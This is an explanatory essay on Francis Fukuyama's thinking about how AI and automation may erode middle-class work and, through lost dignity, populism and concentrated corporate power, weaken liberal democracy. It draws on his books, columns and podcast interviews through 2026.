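# Francis Fukuyama on AI, Automation and the Loss of Work in Liberal Societies

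## Why do work and the middle class matter in Fukuyama's account of liberal democracy?

Francis Fukuyama is an American political scientist at Stanford University who writes about how political orders arise and why they decay. He worked in the US State Department and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, before his 1989 essay "The End of History?" made him famous. His later books cover trust, biotechnology, the state and identity, and his memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, came out in September 2026. In recent years he has also discussed, mostly in brief remarks, what artificial intelligence will do to jobs. Those remarks draw on a much older theory of what people want from work and from politics.

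### What came to an end

Fukuyama used "History", with a capital H, in the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's sense, to mean a single process in which human societies develop from one form to the next. He argued that this process has no further form to reach because no rival system answers human needs better than liberal democracy. The essay's title led many people to misread this argument. Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, which expanded the essay into a book, noted that people kept citing events such as the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing. He had never denied that such events would happen. He also accepted that some countries might never become stable democracies and that others might slide back into theocracy or military rule. He blamed the many injustices in existing democracies on the incomplete application of liberty and equality,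 not on the principles themselves.

Half of Fukuyama's argument is economic. Science makes countries richer and better armed, so states have to modernise to stay independent, and modern economies tend towards capitalism. This explains factories, offices and universal schooling but not democracy, because authoritarian governments can also run growing market economies. If people wanted only material goods, he argued, they would have been content in Franco's Spain, or in South Korea and Brazil under military rule.

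To explain why they weren't, he went back to Plato, who divided the soul into desire, reason and thymos, the part that wants its worth acknowledged. Fukuyama uses the word for people's demand that others recognise their worth or standing. People get angry when others rate them below their own estimate of themselves, and ashamed when they fall short of it. He coined the terms isothymia, for the desire to be recognised as the equal of others, and megalothymia, for the desire to be recognised as superior. Democracy addresses isothymia by giving everyone the same rights, and it offers ambitious people fairly safe outlets, such as running for office.

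In Hegel's account, as Fukuyama retells it, history begins with a fight over prestige, and the man who gives in for fear of death becomes the other's slave. The master then has little to do except consume and fight again, while the slave has to work and discovers that he can turn natural materials into something he first imagined. He makes tools, then tools to make tools, and so recovers the humanity he gave up in the fight. Liberal economists have traditionally treated labour as an unpleasant thing people do for pay. Fukuyama thought this left out the desire for recognition, which he argued also motivated the Protestant entrepreneurs of early capitalism and the modernisers of nineteenth-century Japan.

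### Two ways to be dissatisfied

Does liberal democracy really satisfy thymos? Fukuyama gave the last part of the 1992 book to two reasons for doubting it.

Critics on the left argue that people with equal rights still don't get equal respect, because their jobs and incomes are so unequal. Fukuyama largely agreed, writing that garbage men will always get less respect than brain surgeons and that "the unemployed will have less dignity yet." He thought poverty in a prosperous country injures people's dignity more than their bodies, since politicians don't court the poor and the police don't protect their rights with much vigour. General economic growth cannot repair this injury as long as some people remain poorer than others, and may even make it feel worse. Fukuyama took from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy, the idea that people resign themselves to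 vast, long-settled differences but resent the small ones that remain when classes draw closer together.

In Fukuyama's account, "middle-class society" makes the remaining inequality bearable. He considered the phrase a misnomer, because the social structure still looks like a pyramid. But its middle is large, and there is enough social mobility for almost everyone to think of themselves as at least potentially middle class. They can then attribute the remaining differences to talent or the division of labour. He warned that a later generation might be less willing to accept those differences.

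The doubt from the right comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, and Fukuyama thought it the more serious of the two. Nietzsche's "last man" is secure and comfortable, with nothing to strive for. In the passage Fukuyama quotes, "One still works, for work is a form of entertainment." But the last man has nothing difficult enough to take pride in, and Fukuyama tied self-respect to accomplishment, "no matter how humble". Fukuyama had already predicted "a very sad time" and "centuries of boredom" in his 1989 essay, in lines that Education Week (1989) picked out. He feared that people who cannot bear this life will start fighting for prestige again, this time with modern weapons.

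Fukuyama still holds that fear. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Prospect, he presented the populist wave as partly confirming it. He also suggested that the end of history may turn out to be cyclical, in that a generation with no memory of dictatorship experiments with illiberal rule, learns how bad it is, and returns to liberal democracy.

A worker replaced by a machine could lose standing if he has no wage, or begin to resemble the last man if he has a comfortable income and nothing to do. This is an inference from Fukuyama's theory, since in these chapters he was writing about class and boredom, not AI.

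### Economic loss as a loss of standing

By the time of *Identity: The Demand for Dignity and the Politics of Resentment* (2018), which Fukuyama wrote in response to the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump, the first kind of trouble had become his main concern. In a talk about the book, published by the Carnegie Council as *Identity* (2018), he partly accepted the usual explanation that globalisation had made the world richer while middle classes in developed countries lost ground. He called this "an important trigger", but thought the explanation left out thymos, "the part of the human psychology that the economists just don't get".

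In *Against Identity Politics*, an essay adapted from the book, Fukuyama (2018) wrote that individuals often feel economic distress "more as a loss of identity than as a loss of resources". People who fear dropping out of the middle class believe that the elites above them don't see them and that the poor below them get unfair favours. They think hard work should earn respect, and that theirs no longer does.

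Fukuyama based the idea of invisibility on Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Smith argued that since even a common labourer's wage covers the necessities, people seek wealth because they want others to notice them and approve. In an interview with Gardels (2018), Fukuyama said that the rich man "glories" in his riches while nobody sees the poor man, and concluded that relative income affects happiness more than absolute income does. He had used the same passage from Smith in 1992. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith, Francis Fukuyama, and the Indignity of UBI* (2021), an essay by Thomas Koenig, quotes Fukuyama's conclusion in *Identity* that people in rich countries feel the pain of poverty "more often as a loss of dignity". On this view, a job provides both money and a public sign that the holder does something useful, which is why Fukuyama distrusts proposals to replace wages with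 a basic income.

As evidence, Fukuyama pointed to social breakdown among Americans with no more than a high school education. Black workers in cities such as Detroit lost industrial jobs from the 1970s, and crime, crack cocaine and family breakdown followed. Something similar then happened to the white working class, where the share of children growing up with a single parent rose from about 22 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2017. But these figures would look much the same if the whole problem were a shortage of money. His political evidence is better. Many Trump voters had never lost a factory job to China, as he told the Carnegie Council, and nationalists have had more success with people in decline than left-wing parties that appeal to economic class. Both facts are hard to explain in purely material terms. They also give some reason to doubt that new jobs would solve the problem, since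 people in secure work evidently felt slighted too.

### "The Future of History"

Fukuyama gave his fullest account of how lost work might damage democracy before *Identity*, in *The Future of History*, a 2012 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He asked whether liberal democracy could survive the decline of the middle class. He defined that class quite broadly, as people who are neither at the top nor at the bottom by income, have at least a secondary education, and own property, durable goods or a business.

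Fukuyama's reasons for thinking that democracy rests on work and the middle class are mainly historical. Liberalism grew up with the commercial and then the industrial middle class of seventeenth-century Europe, who wanted the law to protect their property from the state. It was not democratic at first, and the English parliament of 1689 represented less than a tenth of the population. In the nineteenth century a large industrial working class appeared with no share in power, and communists and liberal democrats competed for its loyalty. Marx expected the workers to stay poor and become the majority, but their living standards kept rising, services overtook manufacturing, and many workers or their children joined the middle class. Once most people had something to lose, revolution no longer appealed to them. Fukuyama added an argument going back to Aristotle, that societies split between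 rich and poor tend to end in oligarchy or populist revolt.

Middle-class people, however, act to protect their property and position, like everyone else, rather than out of a belief in democracy. In China and Thailand, many of them have backed authoritarian governments because they fear the demands of the poor. So Fukuyama's claim is about how many people have a stake in the system, and a frightened middle class might well turn against democracy.

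Fukuyama saw "abundant signs" that the middle class's stake was shrinking. American median incomes had stagnated in real terms since the 1970s, and families had covered the gap first with a second earner and then with cheap mortgages, until the housing bubble burst. By his figures, the top one percent of families took nine percent of GDP in 1974 and 23.5 percent in 2007. Trade and tax policy had played a part, "but the real villain here is technology". Textiles, coal, steel and the combustion engine had spread their gains through employment, but Fukuyama insisted that no law of nature guarantees this. Smart machines were now taking over "more and higher human functions", which destroyed low-skill jobs and multiplied the rewards of talent. Someone gifted at mathematics had few ways to profit from it in a farming society, but could now become a financier or a software engineer. Globalisation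 also let firms move the old middle class's work to cheaper countries. Germany had kept much of its manufacturing, which he took as proof that better policy could have limited the damage.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the most energetic American populists belonged to the Tea Party, a right-wing movement against government regulation. Fukuyama attributed the absence of a mass movement on the left partly to the American belief in equal opportunity over equal outcomes and to issues such as abortion that cut across class, but mostly to a lack of ideas. Marxism was dead, he argued. The academic left had turned to culture, and the coalition of minorities it defended put off working-class voters, most of whom were culturally conservative. Social democrats could offer only the existing welfare state, which was bureaucratic, often dominated by public-sector unions and too expensive for an ageing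 population.

Fukuyama imagined "an obscure scribbler" in a garret drafting a new ideology. Its political program would restore democratic control over the economy, include an open case for more redistribution, rebuild the public sector and break the hold of interest groups. Its economic program would keep capitalism but value trade only so far as it supported a flourishing middle class. It would include a challenge to the assumptions that total income measures a nation's well-being and that people's pay reflects what they contribute. The ideology would also be populist, combining criticism of elites with an appeal to national feeling, because workers had always responded more readily to appeals to nation than to class. Fukuyama saw the danger that American protectionism would provoke protectionism elsewhere. He also granted that new technology might yet create good jobs for large numbers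 of middle-class people, but called this "more a matter of faith" than a conclusion drawn from the previous thirty years.

Six years later Fukuyama was calling populism the biggest single threat to global democracy, so the scribbler's programme looks somewhat weaker in hindsight. It also has a more basic gap. Fukuyama blamed technology above all, but the programme he sketched dealt with trade, redistribution and government, and included nothing to slow or steer technology.

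### Did he drop the brakes?

A conservative critic has made a broader version of that complaint. *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama*, a First Things review of his book *Liberalism and Its Discontents*, argues that the older Fukuyama "disregards the brakes that his younger self was at pains to set up". The younger Fukuyama, above all in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), feared that genetic engineering and drugs could alter human nature and so destroy the equality on which democracy depends. The older one, according to the review, grounds dignity in an "inner self" whose wishes nobody may question, and celebrates innovation as the source of liberal strength. If the reviewer is right, this also weakens Fukuyama's argument about work, because he can say that a comfortable life without work would leave people unsatisfied only if he has some view of human nature.

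At the Carnegie Council, Fukuyama described the authentic inner self as an idea that had developed in Western thought over several centuries, and he complained about some of its political results. When the podcast host Joseph Walker asked him about biotechnology in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), Fukuyama said he still believed that human rights are "ultimately embedded in human nature", and that changing human nature would change those rights. He called life extension a bad idea for society and worried that governments might breed people to be compliant. He also told Walker that history cannot end "unless you have an end of technological development". He expected AI to change faster than earlier technologies, leaving social institutions further behind than usual.

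So Fukuyama is still worried. The reviewer's point about limits is better supported, because Fukuyama lists dangers in that conversation without proposing a limit on any of them. His early theory may partly explain this. In 1992 he argued that military competition forces every independent state to keep up with new technology, which makes it hard for a country to slow down alone.

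## Which jobs does Fukuyama expect AI to take, and how has his view changed?

Fukuyama took some time to take a position on jobs. In April 2023 he wrote a column for American Purpose, *AI, Technology, and Equality*, about whether AI would destroy more jobs than it creates or become "the great equalizer". He returned to the subject that August in *Democracy and the AI Revolution*, an interview with Mathilde Fasting, a fellow at the Norwegian think tank Civita. Fasting mentioned that he considered it "a fool's errand" to predict the long-term social effects of AI, so she asked him what earlier technology had done.

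Fukuyama said economists broadly agree that fifty years of information technology have increased inequality, and that the widest gap is now between people with and without degrees. But he thought most people had missed an equalizing effect. Once machines did the heavy lifting and most jobs meant sitting at a screen, women entered paid work in very large numbers, beginning in the late 1960s in almost every advanced society, and could support families and live independently of their husbands. He admitted that it was hard to separate the effect of technology from that of the women's movement.

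In 2023 Fukuyama still described computers much as he had in 2012, as hurting people with little education and benefiting people with a lot of it. He was about as cautious in an undated interview with Aarhus University, where he said that people widely expected AI to eliminate service jobs but "we need to see whether that's true".

In a 2025 conversation with Walker, Fukuyama compared predicting the effects of AI to asking Thomas Edison what people would do with electricity over the next hundred years. He was sure only that general-purpose AI was "really, really big", unlike cryptocurrency, which he thought useless. Walker asked him to imagine that machines could do all economically valuable work by the end of the century. Fukuyama rejected the premise, arguing that human desires have no limit, which is why billionaires still work. Since "you can only drive so many cars, eat so many chocolate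 cookies", he said, more activity would go into things other than material goods, and work would become "less onerous and more mental".

This is a fairly good argument that people will always find something to do, but a weaker one that anyone will pay them for it. Walker made the same objection, saying that people might have plenty of projects but earn nothing from them if AI could do the same things much more cheaply. Fukuyama answered that people already make and sell many products nobody needs. That doesn't really answer the objection, since a machine could make those products too.

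### "Superintelligence Isn't Enough"

By October 2025 Fukuyama had developed a fuller position, though it was more about economic growth than jobs. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human cognitive abilities, and then superintelligence, which would exceed those abilities. Some enthusiasts think this would raise annual growth in rich countries from 2 or 3 percent to 10, 15 or even 20 percent. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama said he couldn't judge whether such machines were possible, but even assuming they were, he doubted that growth would explode.

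An economy growing at 10 percent a year doubles in about 7.3 years, while one growing at 2.5 percent takes 28. After 25 years, the first would be nearly eleven times its original size and the second less than twice.

Fukuyama's main claim is that growth depends on turning ideas into real objects and isn't held back by a shortage of intelligence, since humanity already has more brainpower than ever. He gave three reasons why that process would stay slow. The broadest is that the planet is short of almost every resource. It can't sustain eight billion people at an American standard of living, he wrote, and at 10 percent annual growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water and energy.

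Fukuyama treats economic growth as growth in material goods. But GDP measures the value of what people buy, and a better medical diagnosis or better software adds value without using much more land or steel. Fukuyama had made roughly this point when he told Walker that activity would move away from material goods. His limit applies well to a world where everyone gets a big house and two cars, but less well to growth in general.

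He also argued that new products come from trial and error. A smart machine might design a better mousetrap, but somebody has to build it, watch it fail and change the design. In his view, no amount of superintelligence could simulate how real materials behave. Fukuyama has some practical experience of this, since he builds furniture and robots as a hobby. But his claim is too strong, because AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system he praised earlier in the same column, predicts the shapes of proteins and spares biologists many slow experiments. Drugs based on those predictions still have to be tested in trials.

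His best argument is political. He had heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that AGI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replied that engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, and unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation. Business owners object to crews tearing up the streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. Many cities also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

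In 2026 he told the story again, this time naming OpenAI as the engineer's employer and Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, as the city. The detail reflects the cases on South Asian water supply that he and his colleagues teach at Stanford. The example has a limit, because technology sometimes lets people bypass a bad institution. Mobile phones, for instance, spread quickly through countries where the state telephone company had kept customers waiting years for a landline. Underground water pipes and armed gangs are much harder to bypass.

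Fukuyama thought Silicon Valley had drawn the wrong lesson from software, which a company can sell to another million users at almost no extra cost. Companies that make physical things reach diminishing returns much sooner. He did expect AI to bring "huge productivity gains", and pointed to predictions about robotaxis by the technologist Jerry Kaplan.

### The people sitting at computers

Fukuyama made his plainest statement about jobs in August 2026, on the podcast of Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who founded Persuasion. They began with the limits of AI. Mounk recalled that in 2017 or 2018 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed to a field outside the window and said robots would be building houses on it within two years. Fukuyama agreed that the link between AI and the material world was the weakest part of the AI revolution. He called Elon Musk's prediction that nobody would need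 money in ten years absurd, and noted that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had just shaken the world economy by cutting off oil and gas.

Then Mounk asked how important AI would be. Fukuyama first named indoor plumbing as the most transformative technology of all. But he added that his complaints about the material world overlooked how most of the wealth in an economy like America's comes from people at computers providing "largely cognitive-based" services, and that AI would replace those people. He thought others were understating the job loss, and that many of those pushing the technology were trying to "soft-pedal" it. He expected the rewards to go to the people at the top of the AI companies, while people in the middle lost their livelihoods. Those at the bottom might do better, "because you're still going to need plumbers and electricians".

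In 2025 Fukuyama expected work to become more mental, but in 2026 he expected AI to take the mental work. In 2012 and 2023 he described people without degrees falling behind, but the people he now worries about include many who went to university to avoid that. They also include many women, if he was right in 2023 that screen-based service jobs brought so many women into paid work, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

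Fukuyama may have changed his mind partly because of his own use of AI, though that is a guess. He has written programs several thousand lines long, but he told Mounk that he now just asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to add a button and it does. He also said that he couldn't have moved his databases to a better system without AI, and that he has forgotten much of the coding he used to know.

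Fukuyama's forecast is very loose. He gave no date and no number of jobs, and "sitting behind computers" covers people in different positions. A head teacher spends hours at a screen, but parents also want somebody to be responsible for the school. Plumbers and electricians are also an odd choice for the bottom, since both typically earn more than the median worker in the United States. And the robotaxis in his 2025 column would replace drivers, who don't work at computers. He knows that the protection for manual work may not last, since he mentioned that companies are building "world models" to help machines deal with physical surroundings, but he expects this progress to be slow.

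The charge that the industry is playing down the damage is only partly fair. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly warned of a white-collar "bloodbath", though his own head of economics later reported no sign of one.

### Can so many jobs go without a boom?

Fukuyama's position may seem inconsistent, because AI good enough to replace most office workers would presumably also make the economy grow very fast.

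This is not necessarily so, as a simple example (not Fukuyama's) shows. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 doing cognitive tasks and 50 doing physical ones, and each unit of output needs one worker of each kind. It produces 50 units. Now AI does all the cognitive work for free. Output then depends only on how many people do physical work, which depends on how many of the 50 cognitive workers can retrain.

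| Situation | People in physical work | Output | People idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AI, and everyone retrains | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| AI, and 20 people retrain | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| AI, and nobody retrains | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the best case output doubles, but only once, which is growth of about 7 percent a year if spread over ten years, or about 3.5 percent over twenty. In the worst case half the workforce is idle and the economy hasn't grown at all. So Fukuyama can predict huge job losses and doubt the boom without contradicting himself. Output per person at work doubles in all three AI cases, so no one could tell from productivity figures alone which of them had happened.

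The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. Fukuyama says most American wealth comes from cognitive work, so each unit of output might need four cognitive workers and one physical worker. The same 100 people would then produce 20 units. If AI took over the cognitive work and all 80 office workers retrained for physical work, output would rise to 100 units, five times as much. Over twenty years, that would be growth of more than 8 percent a year, not far below the rate he calls implausible. The more of the economy AI can do, the more his scepticism about growth depends on people being unable to switch jobs or having too few materials to work with.

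He has some grounds for thinking that switching would be hard. He told Mounk that a good mechanic knows by feel how much force will free a stuck bolt without stripping it, and that a country that loses this kind of knowledge finds it very difficult to recreate. He also said that Americans treat no longer having to work with their hands as one of the great marks of social mobility. By his theory of recognition, an accountant who retrained as an electrician might keep her income and still feel that she had lost standing. But Fukuyama learned to make furniture by watching television and to build robots by watching YouTube, so he can hardly believe that manual skills are out of reach for office workers, though earning a living from them is harder than learning them.

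A bigger problem with combining his two arguments is that Fukuyama considers political resistance when he discusses growth, but hardly at all when he discusses job losses. In his water example, one obstacle was that unionised workers didn't want to lose their jobs to automation, and politicians couldn't easily override them. Office workers can resist too. Lawyers and accountants have professional bodies and licensing rules, civil servants have unions, and most of them vote. If politics can stop a city from getting clean water, it can probably also stop a ministry from replacing its staff with software, at least for some years. This resistance would presumably protect some workers much better than others. A freelance illustrator, for example, has no licence or union, and her customers can switch to AI without anyone's approval.

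### The evidence so far

So far the American labour market doesn't look like the one Fukuyama describes. In July, Amodei's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but The Economist had taken much the same view in May. Its article, which Boyd (2026) quoted in *A More Sophisticated Despair*, said the data did not yet show widespread layoffs, though a backlash against AI was well under way.

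Some employers have announced future job cuts. In the passage Boyd quoted, The Economist reported that Standard Chartered, a British bank, planned to reduce its back-office jobs by 15 percent over four years, or about 4 percent a year. A bank might manage much of that by not replacing people who leave. Its chief executive, Bill Winters, got into trouble for describing the plan as replacing "lower-value human capital", a phrase that closely fits Fukuyama's theory of why people resent economic change.

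If firms adjust by hiring less, young people should be affected first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They compared workers of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by about 13 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Interest rates rose over the same period and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, so AI may not explain the whole decline. Still, this is the best evidence that something like Fukuyama's forecast has begun, although a decline limited to young workers in these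 occupations would barely change the national unemployment rate.

Automation can also do damage that job counts don't show. David Autor (2024), an economist at MIT, called expertise "the primary source of labor's value" in rich countries. An air traffic controller and a school crossing guard both prevent collisions, but the controller earns far more because few people can do that job. Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, used this idea to explain why automation affects occupations so differently. When machines took over the easy parts of a job, as happened to accounting clerks, the remaining work required more expertise, so pay rose and fewer people qualified. When they took over the difficult parts, as with inventory clerks, more people could do the remaining work, so employment grew and pay fell.

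Fukuyama talks about livelihoods disappearing, as if a job either survives or doesn't. Autor and Thompson's findings suggest that many office workers could keep their jobs but lose the scarcity that made those jobs well paid and respected. Autor has also argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people with less training do work now reserved for professionals. That would be good for a nurse who could take on some of a doctor's tasks, but worse for a programmer who stayed employed while anyone could hand the hardest problems to a machine.

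## What does he expect the loss of white-collar work to do to politics?

Fukuyama's fullest answer is about corporate power. He has said much less about how people who lose office jobs would vote, and his older explanations of populism don't fit them very well.

### From the pin factory to the data centre

In August 2026 Mounk asked him whether AI might destroy the material conditions that liberal democracy depends on. Fukuyama replied that technology had always been central to his writing about history, because the level of technology defines the kind of social order people live in. Agriculture led to the first states, in places like the Nile valley, and those states could enslave people and live off their work. Heavy industry also favoured central power, since Stalin could put capital into copies of American factories. In the late 1980s Fukuyama expected personal computers to reverse this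 by giving everyone access to information. They did provide that access, but social media later removed the intermediaries who used to vouch for the information.

He thinks AI will concentrate power again, because it is "above all, a technology that benefits from economies of scale". Economies of scale mean that the cost per unit falls as output grows, which favours large firms. Fukuyama had already written three essays on the idea for American Purpose. The first, *Generative AI*, opens with the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. A craftsman working alone could barely make one pin a day, but ten workers who divided up the steps could make 48,000. A village that needed only a few hundred pins was too small a market to justify organising work this way, so the gains depended on reaching a larger one. Fukuyama says this is why Europe's new wealth came from port cities and not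 from aristocratic estates.

For example, a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion training an AI model has to recover $1,000 from each customer if it has a million of them, but only $10 if it has 100 million. A smaller rival with an equally good model can't match that price. But every answer also uses computing power, and Fukuyama accepted that the need for data centres makes AI "a little bit different" from ordinary software.

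He then argues that the rewards go to the people at the top of the AI companies while people in the middle lose their livelihoods. He had described something similar in music in *Economies of Scale, Part III*. A friend's daughter, a superb cellist, auditioned for a chair at the Richmond Symphony and found several hundred other cellists competing for it. Local people would once have supported that orchestra, but now they can watch the New York or London Philharmonic from their living rooms. Technology let the most famous performers reach everyone, and very good ones further down could no longer make a living, even though no machine was playing in their place. A local accountant might end up in the same position if one company's model could serve all her clients, though Fukuyama didn't use that example.

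Fukuyama told Mounk that the loss of white-collar work would be "bad for democracy", because wealth might become so concentrated that the state could no longer counterbalance private companies. Cartels and monopolies such as the Standard Oil Trust posed a similar problem in the late nineteenth century, and the government eventually broke some of them up. He finds it "rather troubling" that future governments may lack the power to do the same.

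He had given one reason for that weakness earlier in the conversation. Americans don't trust their government, so they don't want to pay taxes. The government then lacks the money to do things well, which confirms their distrust. He thinks the country has been stuck in this cycle since the 1980s. Large firms can also hire lobbyists and fund think tanks, and those that own online platforms can quietly promote or bury political speech. A Stanford group that Fukuyama led in 2020 compared this power over speech to a loaded gun on a table. Fukuyama thinks Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter showed what could happen when somebody used it. He also told Walker that several technology billionaires, including Musk, were moving towards the belief that smarter people have a right to rule.

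### How strong is the argument about scale?

The economics of AI partly support him. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) found significant economies of scale in large AI models, mainly because training them is so expensive, and warned that the market could become a natural monopoly. But in the working-paper version, they also described "fierce competition among the leading players". If several companies sell models of about the same quality, prices fall and much of the gain goes to their customers. An insurer that replaced its claims staff would then keep most of the savings. The staff would still be out of work, but the money would be spread among the owners and customers of thousands of ordinary firms. So mass job loss doesn't depend on a few AI companies taking over the economy, and a government could prevent that without saving the jobs.

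Scale also can't be the whole problem, because the middle class grew up around steel mills and car plants, which had large economies of scale. Those plants needed thousands of workers, who could strike, while an AI company can serve millions of people with a fairly small staff. Fukuyama made this point about employment in his 2012 essay, and his argument about AI depends on it more than he acknowledged to Mounk.

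This appears to conflict with his 2025 column on superintelligence, where Fukuyama wrote that the economic benefits of AI "will not scale so easily" as those of software. Both claims can be true, since a company can sell its model to everyone while farms and building sites change little. But if both are true and the economy hardly grows, large gains for AI companies have to come mostly out of other people's incomes. That would make the politics harsher than in the industry's forecasts, which include a boom whose proceeds could compensate the losers.

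The Standard Oil comparison is also only partly reassuring. The Supreme Court didn't order the company's break-up until 1911, 21 years after Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act. Fukuyama has credited a broad middle-class movement with the civil-service reforms of the same period. If AI impoverishes the middle class, the people most likely to demand action against the companies will have less money and influence to do so. This seems to be the strongest connection between his worries about jobs and corporate power, though he hasn't drawn it himself.

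### The people left behind last time

Fukuyama attributed populism mainly to deindustrialisation when Murphy (2016) interviewed him for Stanford, six weeks before Trump's first election victory. Factory jobs had moved to Asia, and America's small welfare state had left the people who lost them largely on their own. The 2008 crisis made things worse, because many subprime borrowers were working-class people who had just bought their first home, and they didn't recover in two or three years as Wall Street did. Fukuyama was surprised only that the revolt had taken so long, and called it "a delayed reaction".

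He thought the basic dividing line was a college education. Family stability and safety had improved over 25 years for the third of Americans who had one, while for people with a high school education or less "the bottom has fallen out". The poorest, he said, were too busy getting through the day to take much part in politics. The biggest backlash came from people who felt middle class and feared falling into poverty.

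Fukuyama gave much the same account in 2023, telling Fasting that populist voters are usually less educated, live outside the big cities and have little connection to the global economy. But he also cautioned against seeing technology only as a source of inequality, because office work had helped women. He hasn't said so, but if AI took over that work, the gap between graduates and everyone else could shrink while the gap between men and women widened, since most plumbers and electricians are men.

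The populist voters Fukuyama describes lack degrees, but AI now threatens people who have them. Professionals in big cities have resisted populism more reliably than other voters. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has said that AI "disrupts humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters" and gives more economic power to working-class men with vocational training. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, quotes Karp but expresses more doubt about who will lose. It cites an argument by Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that complex jobs combine many tasks, some hard to automate, so simpler jobs may disappear first even if AI is worse at each task in them. In that case, the people AI displaces could be rather similar to the workers displaced before them.

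### Disappointed graduates

Fukuyama has written about angry educated people, though in other countries and before AI was a widespread worry. In *The Middle-Class Revolution*, a 2013 Wall Street Journal essay, he tried to explain huge protests in Turkey and Brazil, whose economies had been widely praised. The protesters had more education and higher incomes than average. He borrowed the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea of "the gap", a society's failure to meet people's rapidly rising expectations. Disappointed middle-class people have the means to organise, whereas poor people are struggling to survive from day to day.

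Tunisia and Egypt were his main examples. Both had produced many graduates, but their economies grew too slowly to employ them, and the best opportunities went to people with political connections. In 2011 the graduates helped bring down both governments. Fukuyama added that discontented middle-class people had also led the French, Bolshevik and Chinese revolutions.

A laid-off lawyer would be losing status, whereas the people in these examples were gaining it. Fukuyama drew a similar distinction at the time. According to a summary of his 2013 interview in Le Monde, *Ce sont les classes moyennes qui se soulèvent*, rising middle classes were protesting in developing countries and declining ones in rich countries. The idea of the gap fits young people best. A graduate who did everything her parents and teachers advised, and then can't get a first job because firms use AI for junior work, is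 in much the same position as a graduate in Tunis in 2010. Employment among young American programmers and customer service workers has fallen since 2022, so this case is not purely hypothetical.

Fukuyama didn't think such people usually win. The middle class in developing countries is seldom a majority and is often divided, and he called students "clueless" about how to reach peasants and workers. After the Arab uprisings, Islamist parties with years of experience organising less educated people won the first elections. American graduates are also a minority and would need support from working-class voters, many of whom believe educated professionals look down on them. By Fukuyama's theory of thymos, a shared economic problem would not be enough to overcome that resentment.

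Fukuyama also did not think that middle-class people automatically defend democracy, and he added Brazil to the Thai and Chinese examples from his 2012 essay. He thought Brazil's newer middle class might push for reform, but the system might also buy off its members one by one. Displaced American professionals could face a similar choice between joining a movement against the AI companies and supporting any politician who promised to protect their own profession.

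His predictions about this have a mixed record. He said that China was producing six or seven million graduates a year with worse job prospects than their working-class parents, and expected a threatening gap to emerge within a few years. Thirteen years later the Communist Party is still firmly in control. He also warned the United States and Europe not to think "It can't happen here", citing 50 percent youth unemployment in Spain. That warning proved more accurate. Lecturers at a Madrid university helped to found Podemos, a left-wing populist party, in 2014, and it won about a fifth of the vote in the general election of December 2015. This suggests that educated people in a rich democracy can turn to populism when their prospects collapse, though it may well be populism of the left.

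### Is the internet to blame instead?

Fukuyama's *It's the Internet, Stupid*, published in 2025, seems to undercut all of this. In it he listed nine common explanations of populism, among them economic inequality, racism, Trump's talents and the failures of the left, and concluded that the internet mattered most. He had earlier told Mounk, in remarks that DemDigest quotes, that "a lot of today's populist backlash" came from a ruthless economic system in which firms moved production to Asia to save a few cents.

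He reached this conclusion by elimination. An explanation had to account for why populism rose in so many countries at once in the 2010s. Racial resentment couldn't explain why Poland, one of the most ethnically homogeneous countries in the world, elected a populist government. Human nature couldn't explain the timing, because it doesn't change. He accepted that inequality had driven working-class voters towards Trump, but pointed out that about half of American voters chose him when employment and growth were fairly high. Unemployment had been nearly 25 percent when Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, and inflation had been worse in the 1970s.

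The internet, by contrast, arrived at about the right time. It removed the editors and publishers who had filtered information, and rewarded whatever attracted attention. Fukuyama thought it could also explain why today's populists are so drawn to conspiracy theories. He cited the writer Renée DiResta's example of a prominent yoga teacher who promoted QAnon, the belief that a secret cabal of child abusers runs the world. A platform's algorithm linked the two interests and began recommending conspiracy theories to other people interested in yoga. No one would have expected this from their economic circumstances.

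The two positions can be reconciled. Fukuyama discounted economics because conditions were good, which they would not be if AI destroyed millions of jobs. People may also share a grievance for a long time but form a movement only after they find each other online. The introduction to *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative* (Dalmia, 2026) summarises him as describing both Trump's movement and Germany's far right as struggles for recognition, so he still holds the older view in some form.

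But his own earlier work weakens his case against the economic explanation. In 2016 he called populism a delayed reaction to the financial crisis. If reactions can take eight years, low unemployment on election day doesn't rule out an economic cause. And according to *Identity*, economic change hurts people by lowering their standing relative to others. National figures for growth and employment don't measure that loss, and a former steelworker who now stocks shelves still counts as employed.

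The essay does add to the doubt about whether new jobs would weaken populism, since it grew this strong in good times.

### Robots and the radical right

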